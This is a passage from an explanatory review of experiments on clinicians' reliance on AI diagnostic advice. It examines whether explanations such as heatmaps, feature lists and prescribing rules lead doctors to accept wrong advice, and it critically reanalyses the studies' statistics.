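There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without. The mistakes were larger under time pressure, at 28 percentage points from the true value instead of 19, but with so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily explain the difference. There is better evidence that pressure increased reliance, since the experts' average weight of advice, in a version that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (P = 0.017). But a countdown is a poor imitation of a busy day, and earlier studies outside medicine have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on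 automation more or less.

The experts also corrected 29 wrong estimates after correct advice, nine fewer than the right estimates they changed to wrong ones. Yet their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Advice can bring most estimates a little closer to the truth while moving a few to the wrong side of the threshold for a reliable genetic test. The program displayed explanations with all its predictions, so these results don't show the effect of advice without explanations.

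Clinicians have less basis for questioning AI advice in difficult cases. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful for abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of a lung, which physicians often miss. A physician who has overlooked a collapsed lung sees nothing that contradicts advice reporting a different finding.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians might discover a program's mistakes by watching what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI gave each patient a meaningless label, marking half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

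In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, regardless of their label. Physicians gave it to 89 percent of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians were therefore almost exactly right about the "low sensitivity" patients and wrong about the "high sensitivity" ones. By following the label, they had produced evidence that seemed to confirm it. They had treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, so they hardly saw what happened to such patients without the drug. They also saw more of these patients recover, about 19 compared with 14 in the "low sensitivity" group, because they had treated more of them.

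In the second experiment the drug was useless, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for patients the AI labeled "high sensitivity" and 47 for the others. The labels account for this difference of about 20 points, but not for all of the overrating. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and no physician worked without the labels for comparison.

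Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could be reasonable for physicians who know nothing about a disease or its treatment. That is a good defence of the physicians' first few decisions, but it is less convincing for the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Even then, they would have had to keep careful count to discover the mistake.

### Are rare errors harder to catch?

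A clinician who has seen 200 correct AI readings in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Goddard describes studies, many of them from aviation, in which people became complacent when automation was highly but not perfectly reliable. Less reliable automation sometimes led to better performance because people stayed alert. But complacency mostly appears when people monitor a system while doing other tasks, so a radiologist who studies one image at a time may behave differently.

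The medical experiments above can't settle the question, because none of them varied how often the advice was wrong. The advice was also wrong often, for 25 percent of the X-rays and for 30 percent of the mammograms after the first ten. The 2026 experiments used a pathology program that often made mistakes and patient labels that were worthless throughout. A proper test would place the same wrong advice among a few correct readings in one condition and among several hundred in another.

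Even if rare errors turn out to be harder to catch, they may harm fewer patients. If a program is wrong on 25 of 100 X-rays and a physician catches half of the errors, she misses 12 or 13. If the program is wrong on only two, she misses at most two, even if she never checks its advice.

### Good advice that clinicians reject

Physicians in the 2021 X-ray experiment also underrelied on correct advice. The published figures imply that radiologists accepted about 90 percent of correct advice and the other physicians only about 75 percent. Over eight cases, the average non-radiologist rejected 1.5 pieces of correct advice and accepted 1.2 pieces of wrong advice. Underreliance therefore led these physicians to miss more right answers than overreliance did, even though a quarter of the advice was wrong.

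Overreliance was the bigger problem for radiologists, who on average accepted 1.0 piece of wrong advice and rejected 0.6 pieces of correct advice. With a more accurate program, rejecting correct advice would become the bigger problem. If the advice were wrong in only 5 of 100 cases and radiologists behaved the same way, they would reject correct advice about nine times and accept wrong advice two or three times.

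By these figures, the less expert physicians accepted less advice overall than radiologists did, about 72 percent compared with 80 percent. They were mainly worse at telling correct advice from wrong. Gaube and colleagues conclude instead that these physicians were particularly inclined to agree with advice.

Other clinicians also did not always follow correct advice. On everyday skin lesions, correct advice raised general practitioners' accuracy from 74 to 87 percent, so about half of their initial errors remained. Even very experienced radiologists gave a different rating on about 18 percent of the mammograms that the AI rated correctly. The pathology experts seemed reluctant to accept any estimate that contradicted their own, right or wrong. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while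 the model alone scored 92 percent.

### From planted errors to patients

Researchers who plant errors usually choose believable ones, but real software also makes mistakes that clinicians can easily dismiss. Goddard cites a study in which computer-aided detection did not mislead people, mostly because its false alarms looked different from the mistakes people make. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how often clinicians would follow real software's errors.

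The mix of patients is artificial too. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how radiologists respond when half of the mammograms they read show cancer. Radiologists in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, found cancer in only five or six of every 1,000 women. Radiologists who expect cancer in half the images may well treat a false alarm more seriously than those who rarely see cancer.

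Evidence from real patients is messier, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment. These clinicians resisted wrong advice more often than most of the physicians in the X-ray experiment.

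Disagreement with a program can also make clinicians more careful. In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, a 2026 interview study in Manila, tuberculosis screening staff said they examined patients more thoroughly when the software's result differed from their own assessment. The interviews don't show how often staff did this or whether they caught the software's errors.

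Clinicians can follow some wrong advice and still do better with AI overall. In MASAI, which included more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, 1.5 percent of healthy women in each group received a false alarm.

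## Do explanations make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice?

There is little direct evidence that explanations make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two experiments with more than 200 clinicians each, explaining wrong advice did not raise or lower clinicians' accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a modest effect, and some kinds of explanation may be more persuasive than others.

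To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare how often clinicians accept the same wrong advice with and without the explanation. Suppose physicians accept 50 percent of a program's wrong diagnoses when the program explains them. If they would accept only 35 percent without explanations, the explanations made them more likely to accept wrong advice. If they would accept 65 percent, the explanations made them less likely to, and if they would accept 50 percent, the explanations had no overall effect. An experiment in which all the advice comes with an explanation, like the 2024 chest X-ray experiment, would produce the same 50 percent in all three cases.

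The studies that make this comparison are vignette studies, meaning experiments in which clinicians judge written or imaged cases instead of treating patients.

### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients with depression. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Eight of the recommendations were good and four were bad.

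The recommendations came with one of four displays, and each clinician saw all of them:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on patients' diagnostic codes
- a feature explanation, which listed four parts of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- a set of prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for somebody with insomnia

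The placebo was there to test whether clinicians respond to the mere presence of an explanation, even if it has almost no content.

Five experienced specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient. A clinician scored 100 for choosing a drug the specialists rated best, 50 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one. The bad recommendations were all drugs that scored 0. Clinicians averaged 35.7 without advice and 29.9 with bad advice.

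| Display with bad advice | Average score | Difference from bad advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 29.8 | – |
| **Placebo** | 31.1 | +1.3 (−5 to +8) |
| **Features** | 26.2 | −3.6 (−10 to +3) |
| **Prescribing rules** | 32.7 | +2.9 (−4 to +10) |

The ranges in the last column are rough 95 percent intervals based on the published averages. They treat every answer as independent, although the same clinicians saw all four displays.

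Clinicians who saw bad advice with a feature explanation scored significantly lower than clinicians who saw no advice, by 9.5 points. Those who saw bad advice alone scored 5.9 points lower, so the feature explanation accounts for at most the other 3.6, which could easily be chance. Clinicians who saw bad advice with either of the other two explanations scored slightly better than those who saw bad advice alone. People often cite this experiment as evidence that explanations worsen overreliance, and Jacobs and colleagues write that explanations "can exacerbate issues of overreliance", but their data only show that feature explanations did not prevent it.

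The scores also suggest that most clinicians ignored the bad advice. If everyone who followed it scored 0 and everyone else scored as they did without advice, about one clinician in six followed it. This is far lower than the share of physicians who accepted wrong advice about chest X-rays. One reason may be that the bad recommendation was the first of five drugs listed, and the other four were reasonable. A clinician who distrusted the first could pick another from the list without having to think of one.

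The low rate of acceptance makes this a fairer test in one respect than one where nearly everyone already accepts wrong advice, because an explanation could have persuaded many more people. There is no clear sign that it did.

Explanations didn't improve decisions when the advice was good, either. Clinicians scored 39.4 with good advice alone and between 35.7 and 39.7 with the various explanations. They found the advice about equally useful whichever explanation they saw.

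### Models with a deliberate bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

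Each clinician saw two patients without AI advice, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see an explanation with the predictions. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows which parts of the X-ray most influenced the model.

The heatmaps should have exposed the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the experiment, describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. On one X-ray, its heatmap highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Because pneumonia is a lung infection, a clinician who looked at the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

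| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73 percent. With the biased model, clinicians were 2.3 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than without them, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points less accurate to 7.2 points more accurate.

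Given this interval, the heatmaps are unlikely to have lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than about three points, so they probably didn't cause a large increase in overreliance. But a gain of 7.2 points, the interval's upper end, would have undone almost two thirds of the harm. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the effect of the biased model, but it would be more accurate to say that they found no clear evidence of mitigation.

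It is also hard to generalise from these heatmaps to the boxes in the 2024 experiment. Clinicians can see that something is wrong when a heatmap highlights the bones, but a box around a believable shadow in the lung gives them no such warning. Perhaps some clinicians noticed the warning and others found the AI more convincing because it showed a heatmap. The experiment can't show whether this happened, but if it did, the two effects would partly cancel out, and an explanation without the warning could do more harm.

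### Mammograms with and without heatmaps

In a smaller experiment, radiologists could choose whether to look at the explanation. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts on 15 mammograms. A supposed AI offered 30 ratings, of which eight were wrong. One group could open only the AI's rating. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a chart of how much features such as the patient's age and the shape of a mass had contributed. (Four more groups saw all of this after watching different videos about AI, or none.)

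Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that radiologists gave the right rating 78 percent of the time when the AI was right and 28 percent of the time when it was wrong. Errors did not differ significantly between groups given different explanations.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had only 13 radiologists. The researchers report the comparison between explanations for all the ratings together, although only the eight that the AI got wrong matter here. Their measure of error may also have hidden a difference, if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. That must have happened in a separate comparison of radiologists with more and less experience of AI, where the average error was about 0.05 points on the rating scale even though more than a third of all ratings were wrong. The AI's own mistakes were evenly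 balanced between too high and too low, so if the researchers used the same average to compare the explanation groups, a group that followed every wrong rating could have looked much like one that followed none.

The record of what radiologists opened is more informative. When a heatmap was available, they looked at it in 83 percent of cases, but they opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9 percent. The group with the "full" explanation therefore hardly used the chart, the part that made the explanation full. Radiologists most often opened the heatmap first and the AI's rating second. Those who do this are using the heatmap to decide where to look on the mammogram before they know the rating it is supposed to explain.

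### Experiments that ask a narrower question

Several well-known experiments on explanations used only correct advice. In the 2023 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, marking the relevant part of the X-ray made physicians in internal and emergency medicine 5.7 percent more accurate (P = 0.042). The gain for radiologists was 3.4 percent and could have been chance. The non-radiologists also rated the marked advice about a quarter of a point better on a seven-point scale.

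The marks may have produced this gain by helping physicians see the abnormality for themselves, in which case they might also help physicians notice when there is nothing there. Or they may have made physicians more willing to accept any advice, which would lead to more mistakes when the advice is wrong. Both would lead to more right answers when the advice is correct, so the gain doesn't show which happened. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, which it acknowledges. So does a result from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, where people without medical training read radiology reports. When they had first misunderstood a report and the AI was right, 88.9 percent reached the right answer with an explanation and 76.4 percent without one.

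Other experiments measure accuracy over right and wrong advice together. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

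An average like this can hide an increase in overreliance. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 scans and readers accept five of its ten wrong predictions. If an explanation leads them to accept two more correct predictions and one more wrong one, their overall accuracy goes up by one point, but they accept 60 percent of the wrong advice instead of 50 percent.

For some decisions, such as what doses to give for sepsis, experts disagree, so nobody can say which advice is wrong. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for sepsis patients shown on a computer screen. The doctors saw some patients without advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation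 and a simple explanation of which patient data had contributed most to it.

The AI's recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres per hour without an explanation and by 85 with one. For the other drug, the shift was the same in both conditions. The doctors therefore gave the AI's advice about as much weight whether or not it came with an explanation. How useful they said the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, and several commented that the factors the AI listed did not seem physiologically plausible. These results count against the idea that any explanation makes advice more persuasive, but they can't show whether the doctors were right to follow it. (The same group's later eye-tracking study did include unsafe doses, but it showed explanations with all of them.)

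In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, differences in the AI's output also did not sway radiologists assessing lung nodules. But the radiologists revised their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's results, which left few decisions for any explanation to influence.

### Ten clinicians, different responses

An explanation could make some clinicians more trusting and others more sceptical, which would leave no effect on average. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) looked at individuals as well as averages. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation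 compared parts of the ultrasound image with parts of images from the AI's training data.

On average, the clinicians' estimates were off by 23.5 days without the AI, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. Neither the improvement from the explanation (P = 0.6) nor the change in how often the clinicians agreed with the AI (from 70 to 73 percent) was significant.

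The individual results varied far more. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49 to 98 percent when she saw explanations, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Two agreed with the AI every time in both stages, so explanations could not increase their reliance. With explanations, some clinicians became more accurate and others less.

Nicolson and colleagues could not use a clinician's age, experience or earlier opinion of AI to predict who would benefit from explanations. The only factor associated with improvement was whether clinicians said afterwards that the explanations had helped (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). This result is uncertain because the study had only ten participants. It would also be of limited use to a hospital, because it identifies the clinicians who benefit only after they have used the explanations. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast,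 clinicians could not tell whether the explanations had helped them.

The researchers also measured whether reliance was appropriate. They counted a clinician as overrelying if she used the AI's estimate when it was worse than her own. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8 to 69.2 percent with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Underreliance was more than twice as common as overreliance in the final stage, so for this task the clinicians would have gained more from accepting good estimates than from rejecting bad ones. This is not surprising, because the AI alone was off by only 9.4 days and the clinicians had not trained to estimate age by eye.

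Explanations always came in the last stage, so any change in these figures could also reflect practice or fatigue. The same ten clinicians took part in every stage, but the statistical tests treat them as different people each time, which usually makes a real change harder to detect.

### What the reviews count

The reviews describe the evidence as mixed. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

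Only two of the five studies that found an improvement could show that explanations help when some of the advice is wrong. In the 2023 X-ray experiment and the strep throat experiment, the AI was always right, and the 2024 chest X-ray experiment made no such comparison. The six studies that found no effect include the experiment with biased models.

In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024), one of the two studies with worse performance, 30 optometrists each assessed 30 patients with suspected retinal disease. They had no AI for ten patients, an AI's diagnosis for another ten, and both the diagnosis and the AI's segmentation, which divides the eye scan into its parts, for the last ten. According to Jackson and colleagues, the optometrists trusted the AI more when they also saw the segmentation,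 but they did worse. This study and the other, on skin cancer, are the clearest signs that explanations can do harm, but we can't tell from a lower overall score whether clinicians accepted more wrong diagnoses or rejected more correct ones.

Leaving aside the 2024 chest X-ray experiment, the review lists two studies in which explanations led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. One is the antidepressant experiment, where bad advice with an explanation was not significantly worse than bad advice alone. The other is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which the review also counts among the five with better performance. The review reports that explanations made people in this experiment more likely to accept correct advice too. If so, the explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept advice in general, and they still performed better because most of the advice was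 right.

In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, one on suicide prevention and one on diagnosing COVID-19, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice, as designers of explanations hope. Perhaps the explanations made the errors easier to notice. But the review reports this as a change in attitudes, not in reliance. Across all ten studies of attitudes, explanations raised trust or similar measures in four, lowered them in three and made no difference in three.

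*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation.

This count is weak evidence about wrong advice, because most of the studies measured only what clinicians reported. In one of the five positive studies, researchers asked 295 physicians whether explanations would make them more inclined to trust and use AI. In another, 70 percent of the pathologists and other professionals surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust. A third positive study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Some of the studies that found no effect measured clinicians' confidence in their own diagnosis, which is not the same as trust in the AI. Rosenbacke and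 colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

The largest review is by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, and covers 140 studies. Of these, 53 dealt with explanations or with ways of showing how certain the AI is. Benefits were reported in 38, and 22 showed that the format matters, including some where it led to overreliance. Those counts total 60, so at least seven studies are in both groups. A study could be in both because the same heatmap can help when the AI is right and mislead when it is wrong, so the counts don't show whether explanations are helpful overall.

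### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject often move between three claims: that explanations don't stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, that explanations make them accept more of it, and that one kind of explanation makes them accept more of it than another. Testing each claim requires a different comparison, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The best-supported finding is that simple explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. Clinicians who saw explanations still did much worse with a biased model than with no AI, even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the body. Feature explanations didn't protect clinicians from bad antidepressant advice, and heatmaps didn't noticeably reduce radiologists' errors on mammograms. This is good evidence that hospitals shouldn't count on simple explanations as a safeguard,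 but weaker evidence that such explanations have no protective effect at all. It provides little evidence about other kinds of explanations, such as ones that give reasons against the advice.

When people repeat a finding that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, they can easily turn it into a claim that explanations do harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns of the "counterproductive effects of transparency itself", citing the 9.1-point fall in accuracy among clinicians who saw a biased model's heatmaps. It omits the 11.3-point fall among clinicians who saw the same model without heatmaps. With both figures included, the experiment does not support the warning.

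There is only limited evidence that explanations make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Apart from the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, the most direct support comes from Naiseh and colleagues' 2023 study of chemotherapy prescriptions, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. The 41 physicians and pharmacists in the study were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when they came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. This is what we would expect if explanations act as a general endorsement of the advice. But this is a single small study, and the results of the experiment with biased models, which had eleven times as many clinicians, point slightly the other way.

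It is also unclear whether explanations usually make advice more influential. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) states that almost all types of explanation have been shown to affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice. But the sepsis experiment measured that weight and found no added effect from explanations. The similar override rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* are less conclusive, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.69 to 1.20) allows for a moderate increase in overreliance, a small decrease or no change.

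Most experiments are too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose clinicians accept 50 percent of wrong advice without an explanation and 55 percent with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 1,560 decisions on wrong advice in each condition, even if every decision were independent. The antidepressant experiment had at most 220 per display. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 390 decisions per condition, which a large vignette study could collect. The existing experiments would probably have detected a very large effect, but they could miss a five-point increase, which could still affect many patients if a program were widely used.

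Most of the differences that researchers have found between kinds of explanation concern correct advice or agreement in general, rather than wrong advice specifically. In the 2024 chest X-ray experiment, for example, boxes clearly changed accuracy only when the advice was right. Jackson and colleagues cite another study in which local explanations led ear, nose and throat specialists to agree with the AI more than global ones did. They also cite two studies that compared different local explanations and found no difference in performance.

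In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians given wrong advice scored 6.5 points lower when it came with a list of features than when it came with prescribing rules. This difference may well be due to chance, because it is the largest of several possible comparisons and its 95 percent interval, by a rough calculation, runs from just below zero to about 13 points. If the difference is real, a short, easy-to-read list may be riskier than a fuller explanation that gives clinicians something to check the drug against.

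A 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan is usually cited for the opposite worry, that explanations can lead to overreliance. Jacobs and colleagues cite it as evidence for this. The study compared fuller explanations with thinner ones, so it is relevant to how much an explanation should contain, but not to whether clinicians would be safer without one.

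## Why might a clear explanation reduce checking?

An explanation can make advice look more reliable than it is, and it can draw a clinician's attention to the evidence for the advice and away from everything else. The clinician may also mistake it for an exact description of how the AI reached its answer when it is only an approximation. But an explanation can make mistakes easier to find if it includes something she can check quickly. Most experiments on these mechanisms tested members of the public on everyday tasks, so they show that explanations can have these effects but don't establish how often they occur in hospitals.

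### A sign of competence

People may take an adviser's offer of a reason as a sign that the adviser is competent. If so, physicians are likely to check advice less when it comes with any explanation, even one with no content.

Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, report five experiments on the first step in this process. People who received an explanation for a claim became more confident in it. They also judged the person who gave the explanation to be more reliable, which partly accounted for their increased confidence. Explanations raised confidence more when the source was unreliable than when it was reliable.

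Trusting people more when they explain their advice is often sensible, because somebody who can give a reason usually knows more than somebody who can't. It is less sensible with software that draws a box for every diagnosis, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations with a nutrition app. The idea came from an older experiment at a library photocopier, where a researcher asked to go ahead of other people. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent if the only reason was "because I have to make copies".

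Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw a real explanation and four of the ten who saw an empty one. People also rated their trust similarly after real and empty explanations.

A difference of four people in ten could be due to chance (P = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The empty explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", which the group without explanations apparently never saw. The four who chose the salad after an empty explanation wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have believed the promise. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who saw an empty explanation with bad advice chose no worse than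 those who saw the bad advice alone.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a much larger experiment with 1,626 online workers, is the usual source for the claim that explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. Some workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the workers recommended an answer and showed its confidence, and some workers also saw an explanation.

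Bansal and colleagues found that explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly improve overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5 percent on book reviews. They suggest that people noticed the AI's more obvious mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less.

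Even if explanations make an AI seem more competent, this reduces checking only if people check less when they trust the AI more. Some evidence suggests they do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, people who trusted the AI more made less use of the underlying evidence (a correlation of −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But trust accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in how much people used the evidence. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations created the trust, since some people may have trusted AI and disliked checking from the start.

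### A guide to where to look

People may also accept more wrong advice because an explanation changes what they look at. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations for the reviews were highlighted words. Of the people who mentioned using these highlights, about three in ten used them to read faster. Somebody who reads only the highlighted praise at the start of a review can miss the complaint at the end, even if they don't trust the AI any more than before. In a pilot study, highlighting both positive and negative words weakened the effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, as one would expect if the problem was what people read.

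A box on an X-ray could work the same way. It helps a physician find a hernia behind the heart, but it may lead her to stop looking once she has examined the marked area.

*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) suggests that an explanation can narrow the range of diagnoses a physician considers as well as the area she searches. A physician can compare only the diagnoses that come to mind, and she can keep only a few in mind at once, especially under time pressure. Advice that reads "pneumonia" brings that diagnosis to mind, and a supporting explanation strengthens it. She may then study the X-ray carefully for signs of pneumonia but not look for signs that would distinguish it from a tumour. An observer might call this blind acceptance even though she has thought hard about the case.

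This theory differs from the idea that explanations are a sign of competence in three of its predictions:

- Two physicians can trust a program equally but rely on it differently, because different alternatives have occurred to them.
- A supporting explanation should narrow a physician's thinking most if she sees it before she has formed her own view.
- An explanation that names a rival diagnosis, and the evidence that would tell the two apart, should make her search more widely.

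Pham and colleagues present no new data, and existing experiments test the theory only indirectly. In the chest X-ray experiment, boxes changed physicians' accuracy without detectably changing how useful they found the advice. That fits the first prediction, but it would also happen if boxes helped physicians see what was in the X-ray. The experiment is a poor test of whether explanations narrow the range of diagnoses physicians consider, because the comparison image also illustrated the diagnosis the program had suggested. A typical picture of pneumonia might bring pneumonia to mind more strongly than a box does.

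Researchers could test this directly by showing physicians the advice, with and without an explanation, and then asking them to list the diagnoses they were considering. An eye tracker could show whether they looked at areas outside the box.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes effort, and people may weigh that effort against what they would gain from checking. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, but make no difference when checking the explanation is just as much work.

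*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies, in which 731 online participants solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

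On small mazes, seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, probably because they could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference on medium-sized mazes either. But on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the route was a written list of directions ("left, left, up, right, down"), people overrelied as much as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion. People also overrelied less when they could earn 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent.

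The written directions did not make people accept more wrong suggestions, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation works as a sign of competence. But a list of left and right turns may look less impressive than a sentence of medical reasoning.

The effort of checking can explain why many explanations fail to help. It doesn't explain as easily why they would do harm, because people can ignore an explanation that is too much work to check and be no worse off. An explanation might do harm if it offered an easy substitute for a real check, such as a quick look that feels thorough but misses most mistakes.

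*In Search of Verifiability* applies a similar idea to earlier experiments on 29 tasks. On five of them, including the maze task, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and on each of these, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. Explanations did not clearly produce this advantage on any of the other 24. This pattern fits the idea, but the researchers who proposed the theory also decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how the experiments had turned out.

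### A shadow and a blood test

A box on an X-ray proves much less than an unbroken route through a maze, which confirms that the exit is real. Suppose the man with the cough has a tumour that appears as a shadow in his right lower lobe. The program reports pneumonia and draws a box around the shadow. The physician sees the shadow in the box and accepts the wrong diagnosis.

The clinician has checked something, because she would have noticed if the AI's box had contained only clear lung. But pneumonia and a tumour would both cause a shadow there, so she can't tell from the shadow which diagnosis is right. She needs evidence that would distinguish the two, such as last year's film. If that film shows the same shadow, pneumonia is unlikely. The box shows at most where the AI looked, and it gives her no reason to look for the earlier film.

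Suppose a different program recommends stopping a patient's potassium tablets because this morning's blood test showed a potassium level of 6.1 millimoles per litre, well above the normal range. The physician can check this in a few seconds by opening the laboratory record. If the result there is 4.1, the program's reason is false. If it is 6.1, she can use her own training to judge whether to stop the tablets.

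Even this check is incomplete, because blood cells that burst in the sample tube can falsely raise the potassium reading. She might want to repeat the test. But she has compared the program's reason with a source independent of the program, which she could not do by looking inside the box.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that highlights on images, unlike the routes in their mazes, give incomplete information about how a model works, and they leave open whether their results would apply to such images. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the maze studies as evidence that boxes help physicians catch wrong diagnoses.

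### Reasons that may not be the AI's own

A box may be only an approximate guide to which part of the image drove the AI's diagnosis. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. One way to test whether a heat map is faithful is to cover the highlighted area and see whether the model's prediction changes. If it doesn't, the area probably mattered less than the map suggests.

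A physician who mistakes an unfaithful explanation for the AI's real reasoning may approve a sensible reason that the AI didn't use to reach its diagnosis. She would then probably check less whenever the explanation sounds plausible, whether or not it is faithful.

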